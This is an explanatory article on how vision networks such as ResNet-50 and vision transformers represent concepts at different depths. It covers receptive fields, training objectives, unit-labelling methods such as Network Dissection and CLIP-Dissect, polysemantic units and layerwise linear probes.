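# How concept representations change with depth in convolutional and transformer vision backbones

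## How vision networks process an image, and what it means for a layer to hold a concept

A vision backbone is a neural network trained once on a large collection of images and then reused for other tasks, often without changing its weights. It turns an image into a series of internal representations, one per layer, each computed from the one before. Depth means a layer's position in that series. Relative depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer, which puts networks with 12 and 50 layers on the same scale. Some of these networks also encode the distance from the camera to a surface, which is called scene depth.

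A concept is a property of an image, or of a region in it, that people can name or recognise, such as "red", "striped", "wheel", "dog" or "left of". In the usual account, the first layers represent colours and edges, the middle layers represent textures and parts, and layers near the end represent whole objects. The architecture of a convolutional network guarantees some of this progression, while that of a transformer guarantees much less.

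### One image in a ResNet

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced the residual network (ResNet). Its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and sums the products. Each kernel produces one map of responses, called a channel, which reacts to the same pattern anywhere in the image. The first layer has 64 kernels of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), producing 64 channels on a 112 × 112 grid. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's width and height again.

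Four stages of convolutions follow. From each stage to the next, the grid's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles. At the end, the network averages each of its 2,048 channels over the remaining 7 × 7 positions, and a linear classifier turns the averages into scores for 1,000 classes.

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the region of the image that can affect it. Pixels outside the region have no influence whatever. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a stack of layers with kernel widths k and strides s:

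r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

Each layer widens the field by k − 1 steps, and one step is worth as many pixels as the product of all the earlier strides. Working through ResNet-50, with the halving placed in the first convolution of a stage, gives these values:

| After | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
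| Pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| Stage 1 (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 |
| Stage 2 (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 512 | 99 |
| Stage 3 (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 291 |
| Stage 4 (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 483 |

A value in stage 1 can therefore depend on a tuft of fur or part of an outline, but not on the whole of a dog that fills the frame.

These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of the field affect the output far more than pixels near its edge, because many more paths connect them to it. For n layers of equal k × k kernels with uniform weights, the influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). Fifteen layers of 3 × 3 kernels have a theoretical field 31 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only about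 3.2 pixels. The effective field, meaning the region with substantial influence, therefore grows in proportion to √n, while the theoretical field grows linearly with n. The derivation idealises the network, but Luo and colleagues measured close to the predicted growth in networks with random weights. They also found that the effective field widens during training.

The other feature of the ResNet that matters here is the skip connection. A block of layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x, so the output is y = F(x) + x. He and colleagues added skip connections because, without them, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With them, the 34-layer network had the lower error rate (25.0% against 27.9%). As a side effect, an early block's output can reach later blocks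 with little change, at least within a stage. Between stages, where the number of channels changes, a linear map usually replaces the plain copy.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows several choices from transformers, keeps the same layout of four stages with falling resolution.

### The same image in a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped nearly all of this machinery. Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and handles them much as a language model handles words. In ViT-B/16 ("B" for base size, 16 for the patch width), a 224 × 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The network adds to each token a learned vector for the patch's position. It also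 puts an extra vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image, and its final state serves as a summary of the image.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block makes two additions to every token z:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. In the attention step, the network scores every pair of tokens for similarity using a learned measure, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Each token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all 197 tokens. Twelve of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. The MLP is a two-layer network with 3,072 hidden neurons that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token, so the token that leaves the last block equals the token that entered the first plus 24 contributions. This running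 vector is called the residual stream. Its width stays at 768 and the grid stays at 14 × 14 throughout, so a ViT has no equivalent of the ResNet's stages.

A ViT also has no equivalent of the table of receptive fields, because a patch in one corner can affect the opposite corner in the first block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues checked whether trained networks use this ability by measuring the average distance between a patch and the places its attention falls on. In the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image, while others covered only nearby patches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in the lowest layers and only long-range heads in the highest. When they trained large ViTs on ImageNet alone, instead of on 300 million images, the short-range heads in the lower layers did not develop,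 and the models were also less accurate. So a ViT processes small neighbourhoods first only if it learns to do so during training.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Colors to Classes* that a ViT could in principle form complex features in its early layers, and that only experiments can show whether it does. There is still some reason to expect simple features to come first, because one round of attention and one small MLP can do only so much with raw patches, even when attention reaches the whole image. Unlike the ResNet's 35-pixel limit in stage 1, which is set by the wiring, this is only an expectation about what is easy to compute.

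### Training objectives

Training determines what each layer computes, within the limits set by the architecture. The oldest training objective discussed here uses class labels. The network gives each class a score, and training raises the score of the class that a person assigned to the image. ResNet-50 was trained this way on 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. Supervised ViTs are often trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

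*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training brings the vector for an image closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions.

Self-distillation needs no text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. A "student" network receives large and small crops of an image and learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives only large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student, and trained on 142 million images. In *DINOv3*,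 Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method to 7 billion parameters. Patch features tended to deteriorate in long training runs, so they added a technique called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint. They then trained smaller ViT and ConvNeXt models to imitate the large one.

Two further objectives train the network to predict pixels. The masked autoencoder (MAE), introduced by He, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, removes 75% of the patches, passes the rest through the backbone, and uses a small second network, the decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. The decoder is discarded after training. The image GPT (iGPT), introduced by Chen, Radford and colleagues in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, reads a shrunken image row by row and predicts each pixel from those before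 it.

DINOv2 and MAE train without the names that labels and captions provide, but the human categories found inside them may not come from raw images alone. Oquab and colleagues built DINOv2's training set by retrieving web images that resembled those in curated datasets, including ImageNet-22k, so human categories influenced which images the model received. Training data also complicates comparisons between objectives. The four ViTs that Dorszewski and colleagues compare have the same 12 blocks and the same width, but CLIP's training set is some 300 times the size of MAE's, so a difference between the two may come from the data as much as from the task.

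### Present, linearly accessible, used

Whether a layer "holds" the concept of a dog involves at least three questions: whether the information is present in the layer in any form, whether a simple readout can recover it, and whether the rest of the network uses it.

The presence of information about a concept is the least informative sense in which a layer can hold that concept. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output and fixed weights. If any procedure can recover a property of the image from layer 8, the same property can be recovered from layer 7 by computing layer 8 and then applying the procedure. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Later layers can lose information about the image or change its form, but they cannot add any, so whatever can be recovered about a dog at the last layer was already in the pixels.

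The argument applies to a layer as a whole, not to individual tokens, which can gain information from other tokens through attention. The CLS token is the extreme case because it contains no information about the image before the first block. A study that reads only the CLS token therefore partly measures when information reaches that token.

Information changes form with depth, and the standard test of its form is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, trains a linear classifier or regressor on one layer's activations, and tests it on held-out images. If the probe succeeds, the concept is linearly accessible at that layer.

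A toy case shows what a layer can do for a probe. Two patches have colours x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the concept is "same colour". A linear readout computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and should come out positive for "same" and negative for "different". For the two "same" cases this requires b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the two "different" cases it requires w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, although x₁ and x₂ plainly determine the answer. Now add a layer of two neurons, where ReLU(a) means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise:

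h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | same |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same |

The sum h₁ + h₂ now gives the answer. The new layer contains less information than the old one, since it no longer distinguishes black-white from white-black, but the concept has become linearly accessible. A network with skip connections could also pass on the original x₁ and x₂. On the raw colours, a linear classifier can still get three of the four cases right, so a probe accuracy of 75%, where guessing gives 50%, does not show that the layer represents sameness.

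The example also shows that accessibility depends on architecture. If the two patches are 60 pixels apart in an otherwise fixed image, each value in stage 1 of a ResNet-50 depends on at most one of them. A linear probe on the entire stage can therefore only add a function of x₁ to a function of x₂, which leads to the same contradiction as above. A ViT can combine the two colours in its first block.

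Real networks show the same gap between the presence of information and its accessibility. A linear classifier on the frozen output of a 24-block MAE reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet. When He and colleagues retrained the last block along with the classifier, accuracy rose to 81.0%. The first 23 blocks were unchanged, so the information behind the extra 7.5 points was already in their output. MoCo v3, which is trained to match different views of an image, scored higher than MAE with only a linear classifier but lower once even one block was retrained. Accessibility can also fall with depth. In iGPT, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose until about the middle of the network and then declined, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attributed to the later layers returning to predicting the next pixel.

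A successful probe shows that a researcher can read the concept off a layer, but it leaves open the third question, whether the network uses the concept. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies it, such as the grass behind cows. The direct test is to change the activation and measure the effect later in the network. A failed linear probe does not prove that the concept is unused either, because the next block is nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe misses.

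### Four working definitions of a concept

Whichever question a study asks, it also has to decide what inside the network counts as a concept. Four answers are in common use.

1. A unit, meaning one neuron of a transformer layer or one channel of a convolutional layer. The concept is the label that best describes the images to which the unit responds most.
2. A direction in the space of activations. The concept is a weighted sum over many units, such as a linear probe finds.
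3. A sparse feature. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a layer's activations, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a candidate concept.
4. A cluster or a manifold. The concept is a group of activation vectors that lie close together, or a curved surface on which they lie, as the hues might lie on a circle.

Even in the toy layer, the choice of method affects whether "same colour" shows up as a single concept. Someone who labels units finds a neuron for "both white" and a neuron for "both black", but none for "same colour". A linear probe finds "same colour" along the direction that weights the two neurons equally. A sparse autoencoder would most likely keep the two neurons as separate features, since they are never active together. Clustering gives three groups: "both white", "both black" and "different".

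## Naming what single units respond to at each layer

The most direct way to find out what a layer represents is to collect, for each unit, the images that activate it most and name what they have in common. People first did this by hand. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), paid workers named units layer by layer in two convolutional networks. In the network trained on ImageNet, units for object parts were most common around the fourth convolutional layer. The other network was trained only to classify scenes, yet it had more units for whole objects. Naming by hand becomes impractical once a layer has thousands of units, so later researchers automated it.

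### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a labelled dataset called Broden. It merges five earlier collections and covers 1,197 concepts, which are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The method measures how well a unit's activity outlines each concept.

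1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is its grid of responses across the image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold. Call this region M.
4. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label, using intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums run over all images with labels of the same category.
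5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept.

A layer's score is the number of distinct concepts among its detectors, so ten dog units add only one.

The 0.04 cutoff is lenient. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two overlap on 200. The IoU is 200/3,800, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector, although 80% of its active area lies off the dogs and it misses 93% of the dog pixels. The 0.5% threshold makes common concepts harder to match. IoU can never exceed the unit's active area divided by the concept's area, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels cannot reach 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, shows the effect on two units that matched paintings and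 horses, but for which "brown" was the best label under a looser threshold.

Zhou and colleagues also give a table of counts by layer for the AlexNet units that human raters found interpretable. AlexNet is a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and this version was trained to classify 205 kinds of scene.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
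|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours fall from 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer to 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The layers in between don't follow a neat progression, since objects are already the largest group in the third layer but texture units are most numerous in the fourth. Parts never make up more than about 8%. Raters accepted Network Dissection's automatic labels least often in the first layer, where the concepts were simplest (37% of interpretable units, compared with 71% in the last layer). They accepted descriptions written by people for 82% of these units in the first layer and 91% in the last.

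VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, gives a clearer sign that parts come before objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a segmentation model instead of human labels to mark the regions. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 parts, while units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, the most parts of any layer.

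In the original comparison, ResNet-152 had more distinct detectors in its last convolutional layer than VGG-16, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found that in all these networks, higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because one scene contains many objects. The ranking of the networks partly reflects their size, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last layer and AlexNet has 256, and a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the number of distinct detectors rose while accuracy hardly changed. VGG had the most detectors relative to its number of units.

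The training task also affected which detectors appeared. AlexNets trained on unlabelled images, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles or tracking objects in video, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. These self-supervised methods are much older than DINOv2, so their results don't show that learning without labels generally produces few object detectors.

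### Rotating the units, and removing them

Labelling single units makes sense only if concepts line up with units better than with arbitrary directions in a layer's activation space. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation to the activations, which made each new unit a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%.

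The rotation loses no information. If the rotated activations are r = Qf(x) and g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) is exactly the original output. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. A linear probe would also perform equally well on both, because its weights can rotate along with the units. Counts of labelled units therefore do not measure linear accessibility, and two layers from which a probe recovers the same concepts can have very different numbers of detectors.

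The network uses some of these units to classify images. Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene, to zero and measured how well the network still distinguished one class from the rest. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy on that task from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed. The researchers chose these units for their effect on the class, not their labels, but the units that mattered to the most classes also tended to match a concept best.

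A name taken from a unit's top images describes its strongest responses but little of its other behavior, so such units may not deserve to be called "object detectors". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. There were 1,241 monarch images in total, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. The rarity of monarchs, which made up fewer than two in a thousand of the images, inflates that figure, but the units that Network Dissection rated best for "bus" in two other networks were no more selective.

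### CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection can find only concepts that someone has outlined in the Broden dataset. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for outlines by using CLIP to match images with words. It needs a set of unlabelled probing images and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English.

1. CLIP turns every image and every word into a vector. The inner product of the two vectors measures how well the word fits the image.
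2. The network under study processes the same images. For each image, the method records the average of the unit's activation map.
3. For each word, a score compares how well the word fits the images with how strongly they activate the unit. The word with the highest score becomes the label.

The choice of score matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct names are known because each stands for one ImageNet class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of the units. Soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or soft-WPMI, found it for 95.0%. For a word t it is

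score(t) = Σᵢ log(1 + wᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | xᵢ) is the probability CLIP gives word t when classifying image xᵢ over all the words. The weight wᵢ is the assumed probability that the image belongs among the unit's true examples. It falls evenly from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest.

The first term is higher for words that fit all the top images. If a word does not fit the top image at all, that image contributes log 0.002, a heavy but finite penalty, so a single odd image cannot rule a word out. Although the weights are almost equal, the top image counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth when p(t | x) is small, as it tends to be with 20,000 words to choose from. In that case, an image adds roughly p(t | x) · w/(1 − w) to the score, apart from a constant that is the same for every word, and the multiplier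 w/(1 − w) is 499 for the top image and 32 for the hundredth.

The second term, with λ set to 1, lowers a word's score if the word fits many units in the same layer. Its p(t) measures how well the word fits the top images of all units in that layer, on average.

Oikarinen and Weng also had people rate, from 0 to 1, how well the labels of randomly chosen units matched the units' top ten images. In ResNet-50, the average rating was 0.815 for the first convolution, 0.670, 0.550 and 0.640 for stages 1 to 3, and 0.695 for stage 4. In a larger crowdsourced study, the earliest and latest layers again got the highest ratings, but the differences were smaller. From the first set of ratings, they concluded that units scoring above 0.16 have labels that fit reasonably well. About 78% of the ResNet-50 units scored above this cutoff.

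### From colours to objects in four vision transformers

Dorszewski and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to every block of the supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. They treated each of the 768 values that a block's MLP adds to the residual stream as a unit, which gives 9,216 units per model. They probed the units with the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and 63,305 from Broden, and used the same 20,000 candidate words. For comparison, they also labelled units in five layers of ResNet-50.

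They then kept only the units that scored above the mean for their layer, roughly 310 to 330 of the 768. Across all models, the names for these units included 1,450 different words. They used two chatbots to sort the words into categories and corrected the results by hand.

| Category | Words | Examples | Change with depth in the ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | green, turquoise | Largest group in the first layer, almost absent from the last |
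| Textures and materials | 74 | dotted, woven | Mainly early and middle layers |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | elephant, mushroom | Few early, many late |
| Objects and machines | 449 | violin, telescope | Few early, many late |
| Places and buildings | 270 | library, cabin | Mostly steady, with a peak in the middle of DINOv2 |
| Activities | 154 | golf, cooking | Mostly steady, but about a quarter of CLIP's labelled units in late layers |

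The remaining words were names, abstract terms and words that fit no category, and they accounted for under 5% of the labelled units in every layer.

By this measure, all four ViTs detect simple features in their early layers, although their architecture doesn't require it. ResNet-50 shows the same progression, but its middle layers have somewhat more texture units and fewer units for objects and nature than those of the ViTs. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that building complex concepts may take several nonlinear layers in any architecture.

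The differences between the ViTs mostly fit how they were trained. Captions often mention what people are doing, which may explain CLIP's many activity units. In MAE, which learns to fill in missing pixels, textures and materials account for almost half of the labelled units in the middle layers. DINOv2 and the supervised ViT have the most units for natural things in late layers. ImageNet, which shaped the training data of both models, contains many animals, so the images may matter here as much as the training objective.

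The number of distinct concepts also grows with depth, from under 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. The supervised ViT tends to have the most and MAE the fewest. Since the number of labelled units stays nearly constant, the early layers must contain many duplicate labels. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the supervised ViT are labelled "green". Part of the growth probably comes from English vocabulary, because two units that respond to different greens are likely to share a label, while units for violins and telescopes are not. Only 45 of the words in use were colours. Some clustering methods, which count groups of activations instead of words, find fewer concepts in deeper layers.

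DINOv2 departs from the pattern. Its count of distinct concepts dips slightly over the early layers and then jumps in the last one, where the share of units that respond to objects and machines also rises steeply. A study that sampled only every third layer could miss both increases.

Estimates of visual complexity support the overall order without depending on CLIP's words. Dorszewski and colleagues took the five images that most activated each unit and scored their complexity with ICNet, a network trained on people's ratings of 9,600 images. Average complexity rose with depth in the supervised ViT, CLIP and MAE. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, fell a little and rose again in the last.

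Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also worked without photographs. They started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to increase one unit's activation. In a ViT-B/16, this produced fine dots and stripes for layers 1 and 2 and larger, more organised patterns by layer 5. They judged the results by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the complexity scores, but it supports the same conclusion.

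### After fine-tuning on birds and blood cells

Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned (continued training) the supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, on microscope images of eight types of blood cell, then labelled the units again. The late layers of the ViTs generally had fewer distinct concepts after fine-tuning.

The blood-cell task increased the share of units that respond to colours and textures and reduced the share that respond to nature, objects and activities, as one would expect with images of blood cells. The bird task also increased the share of colour units, but the share for natural elements and organisms grew only slightly, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the markings that distinguish two sparrow species have no common one-word name, so a unit that learned to respond to them would get a vague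 label or none.

The average for birds hides a large difference between models. CLIP gained many units for natural things in its late layers, while DINOv2 and the supervised ViT hardly changed. Yet CLIP was the least accurate, at 80%, compared with 87% for DINOv2 and 84% for the supervised ViT. Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 already had most of what the task required. Learning rate does not explain the contrast, since DINOv2 and CLIP used the same one and the supervised ViT's was ten times higher. On blood cells, however, which resemble nothing in its original training data, DINOv2 shifted strongly towards colours and textures.

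### Thresholds and borrowed words

Each layer's own mean sets the cutoff, so about two in five units pass in every ViT layer, however well the labels fit. The results therefore give no evidence about which layers are more interpretable. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that scores depend on the chosen images and words, and that having similar numbers of units per layer makes the other comparisons fairer. The average cutoff was 0.17 in three of the ViTs, close to Oikarinen and Weng's 0.16, and 0.21 in DINOv2. Dorszewski and colleagues report that with one fixed cutoff, DINOv2 would stand out for having more concepts, but the findings on categories and fine-tuning would not change.

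A fixed cutoff would also not show which layers are more interpretable, because soft-WPMI compares each unit with the others in its layer. The 19 green units lower one another's scores even if each responds only to green. Human ratings are better suited to comparing layers, but the ones above cover only convolutional networks. Newer labelling methods have mostly been applied at the end of the network. *LINE* (2026) names units in DINOv3 at the normalisation layer after the last block, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) names ResNet channels after the fourth and last stage.

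The labels also reflect CLIP's tendencies, and *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of labelling methods, points out that CLIP is hard to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng list typical labelling mistakes in the first layer of a ResNet-152. A unit that probably responds to stripes received the label "zebra", and one that probably responds to blue received "underwater". In the first stage of ResNet-50, several units were labelled "snorkeling", while another method, trained on human descriptions, described them with phrases such as "blue objects".

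These mistakes name a complex thing instead of the simple property it has, which makes early layers look more advanced than they are. The finding that colours come first holds up despite this bias, but smaller effects are less secure. For example, "snorkeling" would count as an activity, so DINOv2's middle-layer peak in places and activities could include units that respond to little more than a colour scheme. Dorszewski and colleagues concede that their categories are subjective but expect any reasonable sorting to give the same main conclusions. That seems right for a change as large as the disappearance of colours.

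CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map over the image, which discards the position of the response, so it is poorly suited to identifying spatial relations. Network Dissection keeps positions but, as Zhou and colleagues note, misses any concept absent from the Broden dataset, such as "the corner of a room".

### Units that respond to several things

A single name fits a unit only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. A unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions, so each unit contributes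 to several features.

The ViT architecture gives a particular reason to expect such mixing in the units that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled. In AlexNet, where the rotation test showed that concepts line up with units, every unit passes through its own ReLU. The 768 outputs of a ViT's MLP enter the residual stream without a separate nonlinearity for each unit, and the next block begins by rescaling and recombining them, so little in this design favours one concept per unit.

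*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures a unit's polysemanticity by splitting its top examples into two clusters and scoring how far apart their average meanings are. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, compared stages 3 and 4 of ResNet-50. For each channel, they converted the 50 most activating image patches to CLIP vectors and grouped them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they follow the images' class labels, and how clearly each one matches a single phrase. Stage 4 scored higher, and they conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth.

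The index does not support that conclusion well. Units in stage 4 respond to more object-like things, so their clusters will follow class labels more easily, whereas a stage 3 unit that mixed two unrelated textures would score low. The separation score's correction for chance is also flawed, because it compares the real vectors with rotated copies, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the distances between them or the clusters they form. Gupta and Kumar's experiments with pasting patches into images are more convincing. Patches that matched one of a unit's clusters raised its activation more than control patches did, so the unit does respond to what the clusters contain.

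Dorszewski and colleagues accept that many neurons are polysemantic and that models encode more concepts than they have neurons. They argue that many units still respond to one describable type of image, that their threshold removes the uninterpretable ones, and that the remaining labels show some of the concepts the models have learned. It is reasonable to conclude that the models have learned these concepts. Their claim that the labels are also representative of what neurons in each layer respond to is less convincing, because a polysemantic unit can pass the threshold if a single concept dominates its top images.

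Oikarinen and Weng's checks suggest that this matters more in late layers. For the most interpretable units in two ResNets, labels fitted the top 0.1% of activating images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label. Colour labels fitted this wider range better than labels for complex concepts did. Oikarinen and Weng attribute part of the difference to the probing set, which has many green images but few of any particular object. A common remedy for polysemantic units is to extract sparse features, which raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer.

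## Linear probes for object categories, and whether the last layer is best

A linear probe takes a whole layer as input, so it can recover a concept that the layer spreads over hundreds of units. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many locations. To illustrate why the accessibility of information matters, they note that a person could recognize danger in time from a photograph of a lion but not from a printout of raw bytes.

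### Fitting a probe at every layer

1. Freeze the backbone, run labelled images through it and record the activations of one layer.
2. Reduce each image's activations to a single vector h. For a convolutional network, this usually means averaging each channel over the grid. For a ViT, it means averaging the patch tokens or taking the CLS token.
3. Fit a weight matrix W and a bias vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives a probability for each class. The softmax turns the scores z into positive numbers that sum to one, e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(z_j). Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.
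4. Measure the accuracy on held-out images, then repeat for the next layer.

The loss is convex in W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two people who probe the same layer in the same way should therefore get nearly the same result.

Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes and averaged channels. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time.

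| Stage | Channels | Probe error after first block | Probe error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Accuracy rose with each block except at the start of stage 3, where it fell by one point. It went from 6% after the first block to 69% after the last, and 45 of those 63 points came in the last nine blocks.

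The regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, since the training loss applies only to the output and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The last probe, however, was almost guaranteed a high score. It has the same form as ResNet-50's own classifier and receives the same averaged channels, and training adjusted every layer to make that classifier succeed on these 1,000 classes. The experiment therefore shows how class information builds up, but not whether the last layer is best for any other concept.

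### Probes for a chosen concept

ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and telling them apart is much harder than recognising a dog. To test for a single concept, such as "dog" or "striped", a researcher can train a binary probe on a layer's activations for images with and without that concept. Kim and colleagues developed this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They named the probe's weight vector v a concept activation vector (CAV). It points in the direction in which the layer's activations change when the concept is present. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, because a set of examples is enough to define it, even after training has finished.

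Kim and colleagues used CAVs to test whether a class depends on a concept. If f(h) is the network's score for "zebra" given the activations h, and v is the CAV for "striped", then ∇f(h) · v is the rate at which the score rises as h moves towards "striped". The share of zebra images for which this rate is positive measures the influence of stripes on the class.

Probe accuracy for different concepts can peak at different depths of the same network. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained 18-layer ResNets on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two concepts. Accuracy for "snakes", which combined the 17 snake classes, rose through to the last layers. The other concept was a border between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Its accuracy was highest at intermediate layers.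 Konz and colleagues suggest that accuracy for snakes is high in the last layers because the training labels include them, while the border pattern fades as later layers combine it into more complex features. The border test set had only 20 images, so one image changes accuracy by five percentage points. The general shape of that curve is therefore more reliable than the exact layer of its peak.

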